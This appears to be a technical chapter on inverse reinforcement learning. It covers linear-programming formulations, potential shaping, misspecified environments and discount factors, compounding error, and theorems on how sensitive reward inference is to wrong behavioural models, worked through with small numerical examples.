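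Suppose there are two states, A and B. The person starts in A, and in each state can stay or move to the other. Staying in A forever gives d(A,stay) = 1. With γ = 0.9, moving to B and staying there gives d(A,move) = 0.1 and d(B,stay) = 0.9. These are two corners of the feasible set, and the third comes from moving back and forth forever.

The dual has one price per state, v(s), which turns out to be the value of that state. A policy is optimal if and only if some prices satisfy

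v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′) for every state and action,

with equality for every action the policy uses. This is complementary slackness again. An observer who knows the policy and the environment has only r and v left to find, and both enter linearly, so IRL is inverse linear programming. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write it in this form.

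### Potential shaping

Adding a multiple of x1 + x2 to the objective changed nothing for a person who had to fill all four hours. An MDP has one such equation for every state. Multiply the flow constraint for each state s by any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add up the results:

Σ d(s,a) · [Φ(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a)·Φ(s′)] = (1 − γ) · Σ μ(s)·Φ(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. Subtracting the bracket from the reward therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The new reward is

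r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a)·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called *potential shaping*. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng and colleagues proved that it always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can lead to a worse policy unless we assume more about the environment.

For example, suppose staying in A is worth 1 per step and everything else is worth nothing. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes back and forth collects a discounted total of about 15.8, compared with 10 for staying in A. A shaping bonus can't make going back and forth better than staying, because the agent loses the bonus when it returns to A.

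The optimality conditions show what the observer can learn. Any reward that explains a policy has the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′) − m(s,a),

where m is zero for actions the policy uses and zero or more for the rest. The terms in v are just shaping with Φ = −v, so they could be anything. All the information about the person's goals is in m, the penalties on actions they avoid, and seeing a perfectly rational person avoid an action tells us only that its penalty isn't negative. (The randomizing agent that Cao and colleagues study is an exception, because its frequencies reveal the penalties.) *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

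### A wrong environment is a wrong feasible set

The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so an observer who has either one wrong solves the inverse problem with the wrong feasible set.

This also means that shaping is harmless only for the discount factor it was built with. Return to the reward of 1 per step for staying in A, and add shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, moving back costs 10, and staying in B costs 1 per step. The discounted totals are:

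| Plan | Original reward, γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | Original reward, γ = 0.5 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Move to B and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Go back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |

At γ = 0.9, the two rewards are equivalent, and no behavior by the person in this environment could distinguish them. At γ = 0.5, an agent optimizing the shaped reward goes to B, which is worth nothing to the person. The best plan under the shaped reward switches at γ = 0.8.

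A change in the transition probabilities can do the same. Suppose the observer has stored the shaped reward as a table, with 9 for choosing to move from A to B. Later the door between them starts to stick, so half the attempts from A fail. With γ = 0.9, the agent collects 9 for each attempt, including the failures. Under the inferred reward, the best plan is to go back and forth, which is worth about 31. The shaping would have remained harmless if the table had given the 9 only for arriving in B.

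In these examples, the observer's reward was equivalent to the true one until something changed. An observer can also start with a wrong model of the environment. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, moving gives nothing, and staying in B gives an unknown amount b per step. With discount factor γ, moving to B is better than staying in A if γ·b is more than 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and sees the person stay in A concludes that b is at most 1.11. But if the person's discount factor is 0.5, b could be as high as 2.

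Now suppose that γ really is 0.9 but only one attempt in ten to get through the door succeeds. Staying in A is then the best plan for any b up to about 2.1. An observer who doesn't know about the door still concludes that b is at most 1.11. If b is really 1.5 and someone repairs the door, an assistant with this estimate advises the person to stay in A, for a total of 10, when moving would give them 13.5. As with the hidden limit on the second activity, the estimate fits the behaviour perfectly. (Skalse and Abate prove general theorems about wrong discount factors and transition probabilities, alongside their results on wrong behavioural models.)

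### Linear programs for inferring rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the observer knows the whole policy. Let R be the list of state rewards, P the transition matrix under the person's actions, and Pa the matrix under some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for the policy to be optimal:

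(P − Pa)·(I − γP)⁻¹·R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The product (I − γP)⁻¹·R is the list of state values, so the condition requires the person's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those reached by any other action. Among the rewards that satisfy this condition, the program chooses those that maximize the gap between the person's action and the next best one, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. It also limits how large each reward can be.

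Suppose the person stays in A and always returns there from B. The condition then reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the program adds up the gaps in both states, it maximizes

2·(R(A) − R(B)) − λ·(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

For any λ below 2, the answer is R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1, which is the true reward rescaled and shifted by a constant. For any λ above 2, both rewards are zero, so the preference disappears. The person's behaviour provides no evidence about which λ to use.

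When the observer has only sampled trajectories, Ng and Russell describe the reward as a weighted sum of features and repeat two steps. A linear program finds the weights that best separate the person's policy from the policies generated so far, and then reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, which is added to the list. Solving a forward problem in every round takes a lot of computation. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire) avoids this by turning the whole task into one linear program when the aim is only a policy at least as good as the demonstrated one. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) extends the duality argument to continuous states and actions.

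#### Learning from recordings alone

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, consider an observer who has N recordings of an expert, each H steps long, and can't experiment. The observer must estimate both the occupancy measure and the transition probabilities from the recordings. With estimated probabilities, the expert's behaviour may violate the flow constraints, so Kim and colleagues replace the equations with inequalities that allow some error. They return every reward between −1 and 1 that makes the expert optimal in this relaxed program to within a tolerance εg. Linear inequalities define this set of rewards, so a linear program can search it.

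Their guarantee compares the expert with policies that use each state–action pair at most B times as often as the expert does. For n states and k actions, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, none of these policies beats the expert by more than

εg + (1 + B)·γ^H + (1 − γ^H)·√(2·log(1/δ)/N) + B·(1 − γ^H)·√(2nk·log(2/δ)/N)

under a reward from the set. Here a policy's value is its average reward, weighted by the occupancy measure, so it lies between −1 and 1.

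With ten states, two actions, B = 5, δ = 0.01, εg = 0 and 100,000 very long recordings, the bound is about 0.24. The second term shrinks with longer recordings but not with more of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, γ is 0.95 and H is 20, so γ^H is 0.36. For any B above about 4.6, the second term alone then exceeds 2, the largest gap possible, so the bound holds trivially.

Kim and colleagues write that a large enough B brings every policy into the comparison. That seems right only for policies that keep to actions the expert sometimes takes, because the recordings don't show where other actions lead. The method sets the reward for those other actions to zero. If every recording shows the person staying in A, there is no other policy to compare with. Even a reward of −1 for staying in A can then be acceptable with a little tolerance, and an agent trained on that reward would leave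 A immediately.

The all-zero reward always passes too. To avoid such useless answers, they pick the reward that maximizes the gap between the expert and a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random. This works here, giving a reward of 1 for staying in A.

Comparisons between trajectories can be added to the same program as linear constraints. Each constraint requires the preferred trajectory to score at least as high as the other, minus some slack. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this approach doesn't assume a model of how people make mistakes.

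In the simulations, one action was always worth 1.0 and the other 0.9. The linear program generally came closer to the right behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method, and adding comparisons to the demonstrations helped further. The linear program also improved faster than a Bradley–Terry method when both learned from comparisons alone. But the simulated person in that test always preferred the better trajectory, which suits hard constraints and violates the Bradley–Terry model. Real annotators contradict one another, so the observer would have to loosen the constraints a lot, and they would rule out much less.

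#### Adding a prior guess

Junca and Leiva combine two ideas from single-decision inverse optimization, the prior guess and the suboptimality loss. With costs converted to rewards, they choose r to minimize

α·‖r − r̂‖² + (value of the best policy under r − value of the expert's policy under r),

where r̂ is the prior guess and α is how much the observer trusts it. The method also returns a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. With α = 0, it reduces to an earlier form of apprenticeship learning.

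The value of α determines whether the method treats surprising behaviour as a mistake or a preference. Suppose the guessed reward is 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else, γ is 0.9, and the person moves to B and stays there. If α is above about 0.91, the method still recommends staying in A and treats the person as mistaken. For any positive α below that, it lowers the reward for staying in A to 0.45, raises the reward for staying in B to 0.49, and adds a small reward for the move, so that the two plans are equally good. Junca and Leiva say that choosing α is an open problem.

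They need more access than Kim and colleagues do, because their algorithm has to be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state, as well as the expert's behaviour. Coverage is therefore not an issue. They prove that the algorithm comes within ε of the lowest possible objective, on average, after a number of iterations that grows with the cube of the number of states, the square of the number of actions and 1/ε². This guarantee covers only the calculation and doesn't limit how far the learned reward can be from the true one.

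Their main test is a shop that can hold 15 units and sells about ten per period. The simulated expert keeps too little stock because it overestimates the cost of ordering and, above all, of holding goods:

| | Order cost | Holding cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| What the expert acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matches the best one except at the five highest stock levels, so it improves on the expert. But the prior guess was already fairly good. The total error in the three numbers fell only from 3.5 to 3.1, and the estimated holding cost moved in the wrong direction, towards the expert's mistake. In a second test, where the prior guess was exactly right, trusting it more brought the estimate closer to the truth, as expected.

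Strong priors worked less well in a grid world, where the prior guess marked a random half of the obstacles and goals. Putting more weight on the guess made the learned costs more accurate up to a point, but too much weight made the method ignore obstacles that the guess had missed and the expert had rarely demonstrated.

### Demonstrations from a different environment

So far, the expert and the learner have acted in the same environment, even if the observer was wrong about it. Often their environments differ, as when a self-driving car learns from a person who drives a different car. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) work out how much performance a learner can lose when it doesn't know how the expert's environment differs from its own.

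Their learner tries to behave similarly to the expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one way to define similarity, which is to match the expert's average features. Viano and colleagues use the states themselves as features, so the learner has to visit each state as often as the expert does. Among the policies that do this, it picks the most random one. The dual variables of the matching constraints serve as the inferred rewards. These rewards depend only on states because, as Viano and colleagues point out, how good an action is depends on the environment. Rewards that also depend on actions can lead to failures like that of the agent that kept trying the stuck door.

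Let D be the largest difference between the two environments, measured by adding up the absolute differences in next-state probabilities for the worst state and action. If no reward is larger than Rmax in size, then compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment, the learner loses at most

γ·Rmax·D / (1 − γ)².

The bound contains a square because the probability of being in a different state can build up over time. At each step, the difference between the environments can send the learner to a different state with probability up to D/2. By step t, the total probability of being in a different state is up to t·D/2, and being there lowers the reward by at most 2·Rmax per step. The sum of t·γ^t over all steps is γ/(1 − γ)², which gives the bound.

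Suppose 1% of outcomes differ, so D = 0.02, and Rmax = 1. With γ = 0.9, the learner loses at most 1.8, on a scale where totals run from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198, and since totals run from −100 to 100, this is almost no guarantee at all. An error in the reward does less damage. If every inferred reward is within 0.01 of the true one, then with γ = 0.99 no policy's total is off by more than 1. (Demonstrations can't promise this for states the expert never visits, though.)

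Viano and colleagues also construct an example in which the learner copies the expert's accidents. One action leads to a good state, worth 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state, worth −1. In the expert's environment, the good action fails 10% of the time, so the expert ends up in the bad state in one run out of ten. In the learner's environment, it never fails, so the learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the learner's return by 1.8 from a possible 9, while the bound allows a loss of 18. They describe the bound as tight, but the example only shows that the loss can grow in proportion to D, because the loss in the example has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and the bound has two.

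One solution is to train the learner as if an opponent took control of its actions some fraction of the time and did the worst thing possible. If that fraction is 10%, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner itself always picks the good action and loses nothing. But this method requires knowing roughly how large the mismatch is, and its general bound is worse than the standard method's.

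In grid worlds where up to 20% of the expert's moves went to random squares, the standard method got steadily worse as the mismatch grew. With the best of several settings for the opponent, the robust method performed close to an agent that knew the true reward. It did slightly worse than the standard method when the expert's environment had little noise, and it also got steadily worse as the mismatch grew if the opponent's strength was set too low.

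Sometimes matching is impossible. If the door to B is locked for the learner, no policy lets it spend time there, so the expert's frequencies are outside its feasible set. Viano and colleagues derive an algebraic condition that frequencies must satisfy for the learner to match them.

### How errors compound

The guarantees for single decisions assume that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones. In sequential problems, the learner's own actions determine which situations it faces. One wrong action can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no demonstrations to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

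Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth 1 point, and the learner copies the expert correctly 99% of the time in situations the expert has demonstrated. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, it loses about 1 point on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 37, an effect researchers call *compounding error*. Without recovery, the loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length when the error rate is small. For example, an error rate of 0.1% leads to a loss of 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200.

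With ten features and 1,000 records, the noiseless guarantee from Fatemi and colleagues allowed a mismatch in 2.6% of new situations. That rate is good for separate recommendations. In this 100-step task, it could mean losing about 65 of the 100 points, because the guarantee covers only situations on the expert's path.

*Behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, is exposed to this problem because the policy gets no feedback on the results of its own mistakes during training. IRL is less exposed because the learner practises in the environment with the inferred reward. It visits the states its mistakes lead to and can learn to recover, provided that the reward is sensible in those states.

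### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

If the learner lacks an ability that the expert has, practice, more demonstrations and more computing power don't remove the resulting errors. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the examples of a self-driving car that can't recognize hand gestures at an intersection and a robot whose body differs from a person's. Such a learner can't avoid every mistake, so it needs to find out which ones do little harm.

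They prove that a modest number of demonstrations is enough for this in principle. Their method picks, from all the policies the learner could follow, the one whose occupancy measure is hardest to tell apart from the expert's. If the closest available policy has an occupancy measure that differs from the expert's by Δ in total, the learner loses at most 3Δ/(1 − γ), plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), so errors don't compound. But the method requires knowing how the environment responds to every policy and comparing all pairs of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

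No practical method can work in every case. In a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues, the number of times the learner has to query the expert or a simulator grows in proportion to the number of policies it could follow, which can be as large as 2^H for a task with H steps.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add an assumption. Take the states the expert visits, and ask how much the learner could improve its current policy there if it could take any action at all, and how much it can improve it with the policies it is able to follow. Let κ be the largest possible difference between the two, over all rewards and current policies. With unlimited demonstrations, their algorithm loses at most

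H·κ + H²·ε + H·√(log M / n),

where ε is the error in each round of policy training, M is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms, and training to an accuracy of 1/H makes the middle one grow only in proportion to H.

The first term is the loss caused by the missing abilities. It grows in proportion to H only if κ stays about the same for longer tasks, which the analysis has to assume, but κ can be as large as H. A robot that can't grip a tool may lose the value of every remaining step, which makes the bound quadratic again. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis ignores how well a policy can recover from mistakes, so κ doesn't capture the danger when a single slip means falling off a cliff.

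Their algorithm also changes where the learner practises. Earlier methods saved time by starting practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations, but this can waste practice if the learner can't reach those states. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it can be better to include states visited by a less skilled demonstrator with the same abilities as the learner. How much this helps depends on how well those states cover the ones visited by the best policy the learner can follow. They measure this coverage by the largest ratio between how often states occur in the two sets. The constant B in Kim and colleagues' theorem has a similar role.

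The researchers tested the new algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route that forced the learner to find another way. Among the methods that practise in the environment, only the new algorithm solved this maze. In a milder version, where a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the maze, it learned faster than the others. It also sped up learning when the researchers changed the lengths of a robot's limbs and the range of its joints, while behavioural cloning did poorly throughout.

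In these tests, however, the extra practice states came from the best policy the learner could follow, which nobody has in advance. The experiments show how much good starting points can help, but finding those points is a large part of the problem. The experiments also measured only the learner's performance. In the maze with the barrier, the learner ends up at a different goal from the expert's, and an observer who didn't know about the barrier would conclude that the learner preferred that goal.

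## Wrong assumptions about how behaviour follows from goals

An observer who knows someone's options and environment exactly still needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how goals produce behaviour, to infer their goals. Suppose a person values option A at 1 and option B at 0, but out of habit picks B 60% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 concludes that the person values B about 0.41 more than A, the reverse of their actual preference.

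Two groups of researchers seem to contradict each other on whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goals.

### Comparing two reward functions

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The discount factor and transition probabilities are part of f, because they also affect what a person with given goals would do. The person actually behaves according to some other function g. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and infers a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R\*).

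To say how wrong R is, we need a distance between reward functions. The ordinary straight-line distance is misleading, as we can see from a person who repeatedly chooses among the same three options:

| Rewards compared | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) and (30, 20, 10) | 33.7 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) | 0.03 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
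| (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The first two rewards rank the options identically, although they are far apart by the ordinary measure. By the same measure, the next two are very close, yet they rank the options in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* instead, which takes three steps to calculate:

1. Remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect how it ranks policies. These are potential shaping and *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. (In the table, this step just subtracts the average.)
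2. Scale what remains to length one.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Up to constant factors, it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from relying on the wrong reward, measured as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

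Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large. The third row of the table supports this, since the two rewards there have different best options. The two rewards in the last row are just as far apart but have the same best option. The difference between them matters only if that option becomes unavailable or the system that uses the reward optimizes imperfectly.

### The four conditions of ε-robustness

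Skalse and Abate say that f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all the rewards under consideration:

1. If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition matters most because it guarantees that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The second requires the inferred reward to be just as close when the model is right, which excludes cases where g happens to avoid behaviour that f leaves ambiguous. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model, and the fourth is that the model is wrong. If a single pair of rewards violates the first or second condition, f fails.

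The Boltzmann model is ε-robust exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward t(R\*) that is at most ε from the true reward R\*. A Boltzmann policy determines how the reward ranks all policies, so the observer recovers t(R\*), up to differences that don't change this ranking.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate used stricter standards in their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked when the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

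| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | under no misspecification | never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | if the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | if the person follows this rule, with any weight on variety |

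(Maximum causal entropy is the rule followed by the randomizing agent that Cao and colleagues study, which gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied.)

The Boltzmann model does best. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone who picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. This person isn't Boltzmann-rational, since they make bad mistakes as often as mild ones. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model still identifies the best option but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. The inferred reward is a STARC distance of 0.26 from the true one. If the best option became unavailable, the observer wouldn't know which of the others to recommend.

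The guarantee doesn't cover the person who picks B out of habit, because the best action isn't the one they take most often. It also doesn't cover an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that almost any sensible model fails both standards if either parameter is even slightly wrong. They suspected at the time that a small error in these parameters would still lead to a reward similar to the true one.

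### Arbitrarily small errors

The later paper shows that no such guarantee holds in general. One of its theorems is about small errors in the observed policy. For a model to be ε-robust to all errors of size δ, rewards more than ε apart must lead to policies more than δ apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, if the candidates include all rewards of some fixed length and the distance between policies is similar to ordinary distance. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous, since small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour.

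Suppose A is worth 0.01 more than B to someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. They pick A 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if it were worth 0.01 less than B. The two rewards are a STARC distance of 1 apart, but an error of half a percentage point in the recorded choice frequencies is enough to mistake one for the other. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because rewards of (100.01, 100) and (100, 100.01) for A and B lead to the same two policies.

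The other two theorems are about parameters:

- **Discount factor.** Suppose the model's predictions don't change under potential shaping, and actions make some difference to what happens next. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one by any amount, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.
- **Transition probabilities.** Suppose the model's predictions don't change under redistribution. If the assumed probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

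Both theorems hold whichever discount factor or transition probabilities we use to calculate the STARC distance. The standard models all meet the conditions on predictions.

The proofs use two rewards that are equivalent under one value of the parameter but very different under another. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right sometimes drifts diagonally. They construct two rewards that both favour moving right on this grid, so a person would behave identically under either. On a grid without slipping, one still favours moving right but the other favours moving left. The two rewards are a distance of 1 apart there, so whichever reward the observer returns must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

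"Very mild misspecification" here means any error, however small. But a smaller error needs a more extreme reward to do the same damage. Suppose an action succeeds 51% of the time and the observer thinks it succeeds 50% of the time. A reward of −100 for success and 102 for failure averages 1 under the observer's model but −1.02 in reality. If the true rate were 50.1%, the rewards would have to be about ten times as large to have the same effect. The same is true of discount factors. If the observer assumes 0.90 and the truth is 0.91, shaping has to move 100 units of reward between steps to change the value of a plan by 1.

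So the theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but they don't show that a typical small error in the discount factor leads to a badly wrong reward.

### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by squared distance. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the true probability of the person's actions divided by the probability the model assigns to them.

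They first show that for any MDP with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they pick a true θ far from the observer's estimate and suppose that people with exactly this θ are unusually likely to choose actions in tiny intervals around those in the dataset. The intervals are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence from the model, but they contain all the data.

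Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this person is very contrived. The person would rarely choose an action inside the intervals, so a dataset of only those actions would be extremely unlikely.

Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least some constant c > 0. They also assume that the true θ is the unique best fit to the data under the true behavioural model, which sets aside both ambiguity and sampling error. Then

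expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is calculated for the true θ and averaged over the states the person visits.

The proof for unlimited data compares average losses, where the loss is −log(probability of the person's action). The observer chooses the θ that minimizes this average within the assumed model. The true probabilities give the lowest average loss of any model, and the assumed model with the true θ has a loss higher by exactly the KL divergence. The loss at the observer's estimate is therefore lower than the loss at the true θ by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a point at distance D from the estimate has a loss at least (c/2)·D² higher. If D is the distance from the estimate to the true θ, then (c/2)·D² is at most the KL divergence.

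For a comparison between two answers under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. If the observer knows that the scores differ by at most 1, c is about 0.20 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If they can differ by up to 3, the factor is about 44. If the difference has no limit, c falls to zero and there is no bound.

Log-concavity also fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where moving up from the centre is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

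They also bound the divergence when the person has a wrong belief about the environment or discounts the future too heavily. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the error, but the constants are large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. At that divergence, the model could underestimate the probability of a typical action by a factor of several thousand.

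#### Experiments

Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three 8 × 4 grids. The observer had to infer the value of reaching a distant goal, while a closer "waypoint" was worth 1 and lava was worth nothing. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and took risky routes to the goal, and others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

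They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

Finally, they collected data from ten real players, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they gradually moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the reward error fell.

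These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number. In the test with real players, the researchers also improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas someone trying to build a better model of people doesn't know which changes would bring it closer to the truth.

Other simulations suggest that the errors in common models are large enough to matter. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know how a simulated person is irrational with observers who always assume Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see far enough ahead to notice the one at the top. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

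### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems on wrong discount factors seem to contradict each other directly. Hong and colleagues' bounds imply that the reward error goes to zero as the error in the discount factor does, but Skalse and Abate prove that the reward error can stay at 0.5 or more.

Both results can be right because strong log-concavity excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use. Adding potential shaping to a reward doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't change the probability of the data either, and c would have to be zero. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, which ruled out shaping.

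The two groups also measure error differently. For the person to whom A is worth 0.01 more than B, a small error in the model could lead the observer to estimate the difference as −0.01. Hong and colleagues' measure would then give a squared error of only 0.0004, while the STARC distance would be 1, the largest possible.

Which measure is more useful depends on the stakes. If the scale of the reward is right, an assistant that picks B reduces the person's reward by only 0.01 each time. But someone with a reward gap of 10 and β = 0.001 would choose each option with the same frequency as the first person, and loses 10 each time the assistant picks B. The observer can tell these people apart only by knowing how error-prone they are. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it is the same for both people.

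Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for using ordinary distance and for assuming a unique best reward, since real data rarely single one out. Hong and colleagues list both as limitations. They compared parameters because the inferred reward may be used in a new environment, and some environments would magnify even a small difference.

### What restricting the reward can repair

An observer who can rule out some rewards in advance may avoid the negative results, since a single bad pair is enough to cause them. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error of one percentage point in the probability of success changes an action's expected reward by at most 0.02. Suppose the observer also knows that A and B differ in value by at least 0.5. A person with β = 1 then picks A either at least 62% of the time or at most 38%, and an error of half a percentage point in that rate can't reverse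 the inferred preference.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a reward that is nonzero for only one transition. The discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal for such a reward, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can still infer a reward with the right optimal policies.

But the true reward has to belong to the restricted set. If it does with 95% probability, and the model is ε-robust on that set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. The observer has to get the first probability from a source other than the person's behaviour. Many researchers require the reward to depend only on the state and action, but this isn't restrictive enough. It rules out redistribution by itself but still allows potential shaping, whose effects depend on the transition probabilities.

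### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Instead of assuming a behavioural model, the observer could try to learn it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of the person's biases. Their argument goes as follows:

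1. Suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then can't help.
2. A planner and a reward explain the person if applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy.
3. Every possible reward is part of some explanation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the person's policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
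4. Now measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, the person may want nothing and simply follow their policy, or they may get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
5. For any explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward.
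6. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

The fourth step works because a short program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy.

In the four-hour example, a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) who always chooses the best option by their own standards picks (3,1). A person with weights (−0.7, −0.3) who always chooses the worst option by their own standards also picks (3,1). The two would make the same choices every evening, whatever the limits. An assistant that used the second explanation would recommend (0,0).

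Steps 4 and 5 depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, take little code. Step 6 is only a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any account includes judgements that go beyond the behaviour.

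The argument is strong even without the conjecture. If step 6 is wrong, the reasonable explanation may be as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity still can't distinguish it from its exact opposite. Including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either.

### Assumptions and evidence that could help

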